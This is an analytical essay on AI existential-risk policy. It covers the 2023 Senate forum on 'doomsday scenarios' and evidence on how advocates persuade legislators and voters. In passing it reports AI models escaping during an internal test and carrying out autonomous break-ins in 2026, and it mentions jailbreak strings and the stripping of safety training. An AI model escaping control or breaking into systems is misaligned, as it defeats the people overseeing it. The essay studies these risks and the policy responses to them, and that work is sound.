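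Blumenthal did not expect a pause in development, because companies were in a gold rush. He favoured an agency that would enforce rules and fund research on countermeasures. The witnesses agreed most easily on reporting accidents. Blumenthal noted that airlines have to report failures but AI companies could keep theirs secret. All the witnesses supported a duty to report, and Amodei said it would not inhibit innovation. California later required such reports in SB 53.

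### The "doomsday" forum, December 2023

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues hosted a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was one of a series of closed-door sessions, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists prepared statements by 15 participants, but the discussion itself is not public.

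In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), the majority leader asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" that would not cause panic. He also asked for new analogies, because AI was not as harmless as electricity and most of its uses were not as dangerous as nuclear power, he said. Participants had already submitted their written statements, in which Andrew Ng compared AI to electricity, Bengio compared advanced models to uranium, and Russell cited the regulation of nuclear power.

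The advocates opened their statements differently. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) began with his conclusions that developers would probably soon build AI that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks, and that with anything like current knowledge they would lose control of it. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) began with the pace of progress. In 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten, and four years later similar but larger systems were writing software. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) mentioned his 40 years in the field and covered bias, disinformation and fraud at length before turning to general AI. It described a demonstration in which a language model wrote and sent a fictional Harvard student a fake letter about unpaid fees, with a link to a password-stealing page.

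Three sceptics also submitted statements. Martin Casado (2023), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opened *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* by criticising people who predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". Hodan Omaar (2023) began *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* with the phrase "God-like AI" and argued that it misleads people. Ng began *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses* by listing ordinary tasks people already use AI for, such as tutoring and detecting disease.

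| Witness | When general AI might arrive | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgon | Increasingly likely within a decade, perhaps within a few years | License development, track and restrict advanced chips, and build nothing smarter than people until scientists agree it is safe |
| Bengio | A few years to a few decades | Proof of safety before full training, and an off-switch for the regulator |
| Russell | No date, but much closer than researchers had thought | Proof of safety before release, and removal of systems that cross set limits |
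| Omaar | No date | An institute to detect general AI |
| Ng | No date | Rules for applications, more transparency, and money for agencies to estimate the risks |
| Casado | No date | Protection for open-source AI, and no licensing |

### Will people lose control?

Bourgon argued that once engineers automate a task such as chess, machines soon surpass people at it for good. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power. He pointed out that people have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. He also argued that developers cannot reliably give AI the right goals, because they grow these systems through training and do not understand what results. He concluded that if people build smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem, the most likely outcome is human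 extinction.

Bourgon's premises give good reason to think that nobody could guarantee control, but they do not show that losing it is likely. He would also need to show that the goals a system picks up in training will usually conflict with human survival. The comparison with other species does not establish this, because those species did not build people or train them to be helpful. Bourgon also relied on the judgement of his own institute, which had worked on the problem for more than a decade and thought humanity was nowhere near solving it.

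Bengio was more careful, calling catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one" and acknowledging a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. He did have some experimental evidence that safeguards were weak against people who wanted to defeat them. Researchers had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had published. Others had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse. These results are less informative about a system that would resist its own developers.

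Ng thought most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amounted to "it could happen", and proposed replacing them with a calculation. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the world's top AI systems would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other leading AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that the rogue system would then gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these figures give a chance of 1 in 10 million over a century.

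Multiplying the figures is valid only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Such steps tend to occur together. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, one flaw could affect them all, and the other systems might not raise the alarm. A rogue system capable of evading them would also have a better chance of obtaining weapons. If the first figure stays at 1 in 1,000, but the second becomes 1 in 2 and the third 1 in 10, the overall risk is 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher than Ng's figure. With 335 million American lives valued at $10 million each, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth $33.5 million on Ng's figures and almost $17 billion on the revised ones.

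Ng presented the numbers as an illustration and called some of his assumptions debatable. His method still improves on a single overall guess, because opponents can identify the step they dispute. For example, they could now dispute his first step, which he supported by writing that advanced AI already knew people wanted it to obey the law. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that this knowledge does not always restrain it.

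Bourgon and Ng disagreed about extinction, but both asked the Senate to give NIST more money to study the risks, as Amodei had in July.

### When should a developer have to prove safety?

Russell wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Since nobody could yet define "safe" for AI in general, he proposed starting with a few clear limits. A system would be barred from copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, or defaming real people. If it did any of these, its provider would have to shut it down and withdraw it. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator turn it off.

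Of these rules, the one against defamation would have had the largest immediate effect. Russell noted that language models were already inventing damaging stories about real people, so strict enforcement could have taken the leading chatbots off the market. He had told the July hearing that the difficulty of preventing this was no excuse for companies. He expected the limits to force developers to make their systems more predictable, which would also help with the long-term danger.

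Bengio wanted proof of safety earlier, before developers had fully trained a potentially catastrophic system. A rule that applied only on release would not have protected anyone in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. But proving that a system is safe before it exists is much harder, and Bengio admitted that people often do not know the properties of advanced AI until they have built it. He therefore suggested that regulators use the amount of computing power in training as a rough guide to which systems to control.

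Ng rejected that approach. He wrote that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons, so governments regulate the weapons and leave motors alone. He preferred to regulate applications, with stricter duties for those that reach more people. This works well for medical devices and loan decisions, but it does not address Bengio's fear that a system might act on goals nobody had given it, which a motor never does. Still, computing power is a crude measure, and Bengio accepted that the threshold would have to change as AI became more efficient.

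Bourgon wanted to control chips because they are expensive, hard to obtain and easier to find than software. Congress would set up a register of where advanced chips are, who owns them and what they are for. The United States would then try to form an international alliance that kept the most powerful chips in a few monitored centres, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Export controls would keep chips from countries that refused to join.

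This plan is coherent for someone who thinks extinction is likely, but it would be hard for senators who worry about China to accept. Casado warned that heavy regulation would give China the lead in intelligence work, cybersecurity and modern warfare. Bourgon had already argued that the alliance could make it essentially impossible for outsiders to train such systems. His argument depends on export controls working very well, and he also asked for more money to stop chip smuggling.

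### God-like AI and open code

Omaar objected to religious language about AI because it polarises people and makes a prediction sound like revelation. The phrase "God-like AI" came from the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI taskforce. Schumer used a similar phrase, "digital god", in his opening remarks that morning. Neither Bourgon nor Bengio used such language in their statements, and their arguments do not depend on it. Omaar described three ways in which very advanced AI might in theory end civilisation: an accident, deliberate misuse, or a disturbance of the nuclear balance between states. She accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right.

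She was also sceptical of proposals for a scientific panel on AI like the one for climate change. Scientists understand the basic mechanisms of climate change well, but research on AI safety was so new that a panel might reach only a "brittle consensus". The same doubt applies to Bourgon's plan to build nothing smarter than people until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. In a young and divided field, a consensus could take generations to form, or it could form quickly and be wrong.

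Casado mainly wanted to protect open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that thousands of people would look for flaws in it, and that university researchers could not afford to build large models of their own. His point about universities is strong, but the one about flaws holds for ordinary software, where people can read each line of code. A trained model consists mostly of numbers that even its makers cannot interpret. Casado wrote that recent advances had "solved" this problem, but he cited no research, although he had just criticised others for offering no data. Russell told the same forum that the workings of these models were largely impossible to understand.

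Bengio thought a regulator should decide whether a company may publish a very powerful model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. But he also worried about one organisation keeping the most capable system to itself. He wanted governments to fund several non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its AI, the others could help defend against it.

### What Schumer took from it

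In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. The first was that AI could do great good or great harm. The second was that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies were more open. The third was that the government should enforce guardrails against both short-term and long-term risks. The fourth was that research on alignment, meaning how to make AI do what people intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk", so the federal government should help it happen quickly.

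It is doubtful that everyone agreed. Ng had written that he saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, and Bengio had warned that publishing the most capable models could lead to catastrophe. Schumer's summary also left out the advocates' most demanding requests: licences, proof of safety before training, control of chips and a halt to smarter-than-human AI. The only specific measure he connected with existential risk was research, which the White House had also recommended in 2016.

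### From research money to prohibition

By 2023 some advocates, including those at MIRI, were asking for very different things than before. In 2016 the institute's Andrew Critch, citing surveys that put superhuman machines decades away, mainly wanted help for a new research field. Seven years later Bourgon told senators that general human-level AI might be a few years away and asked them to lead an international effort to prevent anything smarter from being built. He still wanted research, but thought it might take generations and that there might not be enough time.

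Other witnesses had changed their positions less by the end of 2023. Altman wanted licences but would not say when the danger they were meant to address might arrive, and Bengio thought it could still be a few decades away. The witnesses at the two hearings asked Congress for tests, licences and recalls, which would let companies that complied continue their work, and none asked for an outright ban on general AI.

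In its October 2025 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban with terms close to Bourgon's, but it also required strong public support before the ban could be lifted, so voters could keep the ban in place even if the scientists were satisfied. By September 2026 Sanders and Casar had proposed a ban in a bill.

The reasoning behind these requests changed much less. Critch in 2016 and Bengio in 2023 both argued that preparation takes a long time and should start before the danger is clear. Russell's comparison with King Midas had already appeared in the Future of Life Institute's submission in 2016. Social media gave the advocates one new example. Senators of both parties said repeatedly in 2023 that Congress had acted too late on social media, and Marcus and Russell used its failures to argue for acting earlier on AI.

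The sceptics also repeated earlier arguments. Ryan Hagemann told the White House in 2016 that nobody could quantify the danger, and Casado made much the same complaint in 2023. Their doubts matter more when legislators are asked for a ban. A legislator who thinks general AI is probably 50 years away, as Marcus did in 2023, can still vote for safety research but has little reason to vote for an immediate ban.

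## What moves a legislator or a legislator's staff?

A hearing transcript shows what witnesses and senators said, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Political scientists have looked for better evidence by sending legislators different messages and comparing the responses, and by interviewing officials anonymously. Campaigners have also published accounts of their own meetings. The experiments are the most reliable of these sources, but the largest one on AI did not test a warning about extinction. Campaigners have given that warning in hundreds of meetings, though without a comparison group.

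### Stories and facts

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank. Each office received one of six versions at random. The versions told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, gave only basic background on the think tank. They also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

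*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information raised engagement among legislative offices by 28 percent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for state legislators. The increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 64 would have responded to the expert information and 67 to the story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

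Legislators responded equally to the ethical and economic versions, regardless of party. This surprised the researchers because so much official discussion of AI is about innovation. Advocates may therefore not need to tie a safety concern to national competitiveness to get a legislator's attention.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those in states whose legislature meets for perhaps a month a year. Offices also engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most but are harder to reach by email.

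The experiment ran a year before ChatGPT's release, and its emails were not about extinction. The Williams story had an identifiable victim and a mistake that anyone could understand. Advocates who warn of a future catastrophe have no such victim, although since July 2026 they have been able to tell the story of the break-in at Hugging Face.

A click also doesn't necessarily mean that the reader agreed with what they clicked on. A legislator who read about rivalry with China might have concluded that the United States should develop AI faster, and a staffer might click on a link to find out what to oppose. The experiment is good evidence about how to get a busy office to look at something, but weak evidence about what the office will do next.

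In another experiment, reported in *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election and offered them a report on climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted either public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories or statistics. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. Neither topic was new to the candidates, so the result may not apply to superintelligence, for which there are also few statistics to offer.

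### People with no time

Getting an official to open an email is easier than persuading one to work for years on a problem that may never arrive. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people about why governments do so little about such problems. All of them worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, some as officials in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others at companies and civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years.

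Most of the interviewees already believed that governments were unprepared. One who writes AI policy was unsure how the world would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. The interviewees mostly blamed the conditions in which policymakers work. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable events outside normal business. An international civil servant said colleagues respond to mandates from member states, to the 24-hour news cycle and to rival agencies competing for the same budget.

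Another interviewee, who had left a government research post for civil society, thought that lack of time mattered as much as incentives. He compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about whatever comes next. Advocates can save lawmakers time by summarising the evidence and drafting the proposal, but this does not change the incentives of a politician who gains nothing from preventing a disaster that might happen under a successor.

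Nathan and Hyams also noticed that several interviewees quickly turned from threats to things they could fix. When they asked a British research policy official about threats from future technology early in the COVID-19 crisis, the official was soon discussing how to build a small, flexible body with little bureaucracy and a direct link to central government. A leading AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. This habit can help advocates who have a specific proposal, but it can also lead officials to choose the easiest part of a problem. That may be one reason Schumer's summary of the 2023 forum kept the research but left out the licences.

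Some interviewees thought governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a government adviser recalled that the United States had changed its approach to domestic security only after the September 11th attacks, and feared the same would be true of pandemics. COVID-19 spread worldwide within months. Something similar seems to have happened with AI in 2026, on a much smaller scale. After years of warnings, congressional attention rose that September, which IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes to autonomous cyberattacks.

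Staff can sometimes act without much involvement from the politician they work for. One interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take one part of the problem more seriously. The member didn't understand these issues or care much about them. The interviewee and the aide changed a few words in a directive, which meant that a significant sum would go to research on ethics. This works for a small change that nobody opposes, but a member voting on a contested bill needs reasons they can defend in public.

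The interviewees disagreed about how to talk about catastrophic risk. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and sounds too far-fetched to officials whose job is to reduce risk. He or she suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation". The former government researcher instead hoped that within three to five years he could tell a four-star general that he worked on existential risk without the general taking him for "a doomsday prepper".

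Official language has since moved towards what he hoped for, as Kyle's Munich speech showed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey that year of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and only 17 percent had experience in Congress.

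Nathan and Hyams found interviewees through trusted contacts, then through the interviewees' own acquaintances, and do not present the results as typical of all policymakers. Some interviewees were themselves trying to influence governments. The comparison with single parents, for instance, came from someone who watched lawmakers at work, not from a lawmaker.

### Saying "extinction" in Westminster

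When ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024, it asked them to sign a statement that mentioned the risk of extinction, despite advice to avoid frightening words and a warning that no lawmaker would support such wording. García Martínez reports that by mid-May 2025, one in three of the more than 70 politicians she had briefed had signed.

About a third of them sat in the House of Commons, a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

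García Martínez opens with the 2023 extinction statement. As legislators or their staff read the names on it, some remark that even Bill Gates signed. She then says that she too was disturbed to learn that the people building the technology had signed, and that she asked herself what was worrying them. She explains how AI works only after that.

This approach relies on authority, which is reasonable up to a point, since a politician with three staff cannot assess research on neural networks and has to trust somebody. But the list includes only people who agreed with the statement. A politician who sees only those names learns that eminent people are worried, but doesn't learn why others, such as Andrew Ng, are not.

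She also looks for arguments that politicians can repeat, because constituents and colleagues will ask why they signed. One is that AI is "grown, not built", a short version of Bourgon's point to the Senate that developers do not understand what training produces. Another compares AI to aircraft and medicines, as Russell did, and also to bridges. She keeps such examples short, because a politician may otherwise spend the rest of the meeting discussing the example instead of AI.

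Politicians often did not state their objections until García Martínez asked. One was sure that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous, so she asked whether boards always work perfectly. Some assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Others thought that a country unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet had no hope of controlling something more powerful. She answers that this difficulty is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

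ControlAI's success rate later rose. By early 2026 García Martínez had given more than 140 briefings, and Andrea (2026) states in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign. By 5 May the campaign had 125 signatories, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about one MP in 14 had signed.

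The rise from one in three to one in two could have causes other than the argument itself becoming more convincing. The advisers had more practice, some politicians may have signed long after their meeting, and a growing list of colleagues' names makes signing less risky.

### What the signatories signed

The British statement first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It ends with a request that the government deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

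A politician could sign all this while doubting that AI will kill everyone. The sentence about extinction accurately reports what other people said, the signatory's own claim is about security, and the request is for something the government had already promised. The wording is still much stronger than staff thought any politician would accept, and ControlAI deserves credit for testing the staff's advice. But the signatures show that politicians will sign a document containing the word "extinction", not that half of those briefed expect it to happen.

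Signatories may also have other aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, calls superintelligence an existential risk and wants the government to recognise it as a security threat. She also complains that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes her as saying that success would include significant investment in Britain's own AI. That investment is compatible with her concern about superintelligence if it goes to narrow systems, but a government could also spend it on joining the race she wants to stop.

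lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some of the group's staff among its founders. They disclose this conflict of interest, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

The figures also support a more modest conclusion, that ControlAI recruited faster than one other campaign but more slowly than another. It gained about 94 signatories a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and had won 246 in about five and a half years. But in 2011 the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months. The People's Pledge started with many advantages, including existing public support for a referendum,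 whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence.

The comparison also shows that collecting MPs' signatures is far from getting a law passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign collected 412 MPs' signatures, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act about three and a half years after the campaign's launch. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

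Most bills that become law in Britain come from the government, but ControlAI has so far persuaded mainly politicians who do not decide what the government puts before Parliament. Ministers hear far more from the other side. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Meetings do not prove influence, and ministers have good reasons to talk to companies.

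### Offices in Washington

Akash Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath, he recalls expecting ridicule but finding open-minded people who had many other priorities. They were grateful for answers to basic questions, such as how a language model differs from other AI, and wanted to know how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

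Many staffers said they were worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else would. Nathan and Hyams describe a similar gap in climate policy, where senior officials accept the science but do not act decisively. Wasil counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and could help with legislation. They accounted for at most 8 percent of the meetings, but Wasil thinks most of the trip's value came from finding such people.

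Staff repeatedly asked Wasil for draft legislation. Wasil had ideas for licensing advanced AI but no bill, and later concluded that people take advocates more seriously when they have one. Halfway through the trip, Wasil also replaced a 20-page policy paper, which was far too long, with a one-page summary.

These meetings are weak evidence about how staff react to the most extreme version of the argument, because Wasil usually mentioned loss of control and superintelligence as part of a longer list of dangers. In hindsight, Wasil would have emphasised them more. A staffer who agreed that AI raised "global security risks" might have been thinking of terrorists using chatbots rather than loss of control.

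The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that wanted Congress to pass binding safety laws, held 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, found that talking to staff about banning or pausing work on superintelligence tended to bring "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Discussing mandatory security audits brought "respectful interest" and invitations to return and meet more senior staff.

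Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but he chose audits because he saw no way to help bring one about. Under the group's model bill, developers of the most advanced systems would have to hire private auditors, and a small government office could block a release if an audit was inadequate. The bill would also track large data centres and give the government emergency powers, so officials could stop development quickly if they later decided to.

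Staff often asked Green-Lowe what some other group thought of his proposal, because most offices want to support only bills that have a good chance of passing. His hundreds of meetings made his group a familiar source of advice, and three offices accepted its edits to their own bills, but no law resulted. Two official reports on AI from the same period mentioned existential risk only in footnotes that dismissed it for lack of rigorous evidence.

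### Why the accounts conflict

| Campaign | Period | Request | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, US Congress | May and June 2023 | Attention to global security risks, with ideas for licensing | About 4 strong allies from 50 to 70 meetings |
| Center for AI Policy, US Congress | 2023 to 2025 | Mandatory audits | Return invitations, and three offices that accepted edits |
| The same group | 2023 to 2025 | A ban or pause, when the subject came up | "Blank stares" |
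| ControlAI, Britain | December 2024 to May 2026 | A signature on a call for binding regulation | About half of those briefed signed |

The campaigners asked different people for different things, so their results don't show that British politicians are bolder than American staff. García Martínez asked elected politicians to sign a statement, which takes a minute and carries little risk if nothing comes of it. Green-Lowe wanted support for legislation that companies would fight, and he mostly met staff, who cannot commit their employer to anything. Green-Lowe and ControlAI both found that policymakers would listen to a case for binding rules on the most advanced systems.

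The country and the date also matter. Britain's government had already promised binding regulation when ControlAI asked for it, so signatories were only asking ministers to keep that promise. By contrast, Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that any binding requirement on American developers was at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. That was before the Hugging Face incident and before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban.

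Campaigners have since asked for prohibition more directly. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 on the need for a global ban. In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties signed a statement calling on their government to negotiate an international agreement against superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that volunteers who went to Washington to propose a treaty with China found their meetings hard to evaluate but saw some signs of interest. Some offices will now discuss a ban, but two sponsors and some friendly meetings do not show that a typical office would support one.

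The success rates are hard to interpret because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the email. Suppose 160 accept, 60 of whom are already worried. If all 60 sign, along with 20 of the other 100, the campaign can truthfully say that half of the people it briefed signed, although it changed only 20 minds. Meeting the 60 who were already worried still achieved something, because a private worry has no political effect until somebody asks for a signature. But a campaign that briefed less interested politicians too should expect a lower rate.

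Politeness also makes it hard to tell whether a meeting persuaded anyone. García Martínez and Wasil both warn that nobody will tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so they look for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to share a draft. A politician's signature is better evidence than a friendly reception, but weaker than a vote against the wishes of the politician's party, and none of these accounts reports such a vote.

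The campaigners also had reasons to interpret their meetings as they did. Green-Lowe was appealing for donations and warned that his group would close within 30 days without them. He recommended audits and reported that staff wanted to hear about audits, not bans. ControlAI also seeks donors and reports that plain talk about extinction works. Neither is necessarily being dishonest. Someone who believes in a proposal will explain it with more conviction and may hear more encouragement in the reply.

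*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports a randomised trial of whether briefings affect legislators' positions on real bills. Adam Zelizer ran the trial while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he says he prepared briefings on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators, and decided at random who would receive information about which bill. This let him compare the positions of legislators he had briefed with those of legislators he had not.

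ControlAI could do much the same. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 percent of a pitch constant and using the rest to try new arguments. If her team randomly opened some pitches with the list of signatories and others with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it would learn which opening produces more signatures. If it also invited half the politicians on a list a year later than the others, it could find out how many would have supported the campaign anyway.

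### How AI becomes a party issue

One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said it is rarely possible to make a difference once political positions have hardened. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how positions on AI harden in American states in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They sent a survey to the same legislators as the 2021 experiment and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

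In a survey of legislators, 65 percent of those who answered thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called the social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy to deal with. Legislators who answer a survey on AI may be unusually concerned about it, so these figures are probably too high for legislators in general.

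The parties disagreed, however, about remedies. Two thirds of the Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight or leaving oversight to industry. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI capacity and expertise. The parties disagreed about some uses of AI too. Among Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent, but for self-driving vehicles the two parties' figures were almost the same.

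Jacobson and colleagues then examined four sets of debates over AI laws that passed. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a bill on the risk scores that courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the scores were free of bias, but opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to remove. The sponsor dropped that requirement and argued instead that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. A trade group for bail companies, which stood to lose business if courts released more people, had helped draft it.

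In Illinois, by contrast, rules on AI in hiring lost some Republican support. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, even though it carried no penalty.

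In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups supported it, the insurance industry opposed it, and no academics testified. The following year, a stricter bill on facial recognition won more Republican votes. Six academics supported it, the technology's makers had little lobbying experience, and the bill covered schools as well as the police.

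Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can set off a party split: how legislators define the problem, which remedy they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area they attach it to. They call it "subsystem shopping" when supporters choose the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. In Idaho, for example, supporters presented the bill as being about government use of technology, not criminal justice.

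All four laws dealt with present uses of AI, so applying these findings to catastrophic risk takes some guesswork. Warnings about dangers that nobody fully understands resemble the problems the parties agreed on, while a new licensing agency resembles the remedies they disagreed on. Green-Lowe's group seems to have reached the same view, since it rewrote its model bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. One exception to the pattern was the Republican Lindsey Graham, who was among the strongest supporters of a new agency at the Senate hearing in May 2023.

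Jacobson and colleagues see the opportunity for cooperation shrinking as developers organise their lobbying and AI becomes attached to issues that already divide the parties. In April 2026, House subcommittee members from both parties still discussed their fears together at a roundtable described in Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), but those fears differed. One Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. A Republican asked about fake pornography, and another feared that an AI system with moral scruples might prevent American forces from using lethal force.

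*What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis of statements by members of Congress, counts roughly 20 members who take general AI seriously, or about 4 percent of Congress. They include Sanders, Blumenthal and the Arkansas Republican Rick Crawford, though Crawford does not discuss existential risk. Most members who talk about AI bring up competition with China, and the most conservative are more likely to discuss only that competition. Convincing such a member that general AI is close may just strengthen the member's wish to build it first.

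## Which arguments move people who are not specialists?

Legislators pay attention to voters, and two studies give very different impressions of what voters think about an AI catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But messages about existential risk did worst in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study eleven months earlier that asked Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

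The results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions, and an argument can succeed by one measure but not another. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone but still worry more about paying the rent, distrust any law meant to prevent it, or never write to a politician.

### Belief that the danger is real

People who say they are "concerned" may put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or expect it within ten years. The polls are more informative about which danger people fear. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a survey of 2,051 adults that September. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but a larger share worried about misuse. When Amodei told senators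 about biological weapons in 2023, he was addressing the more widespread fear.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, to test whether particular arguments change people's estimates of AI risk. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, then estimated again. One of the arguments, from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build highly competent AI systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future.

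In the main round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 65 percent of participants kept the same estimate of AI risk, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The small net rise may be partly noise. As a control, some participants read only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. They rated this as more compelling than most of the real arguments, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did.

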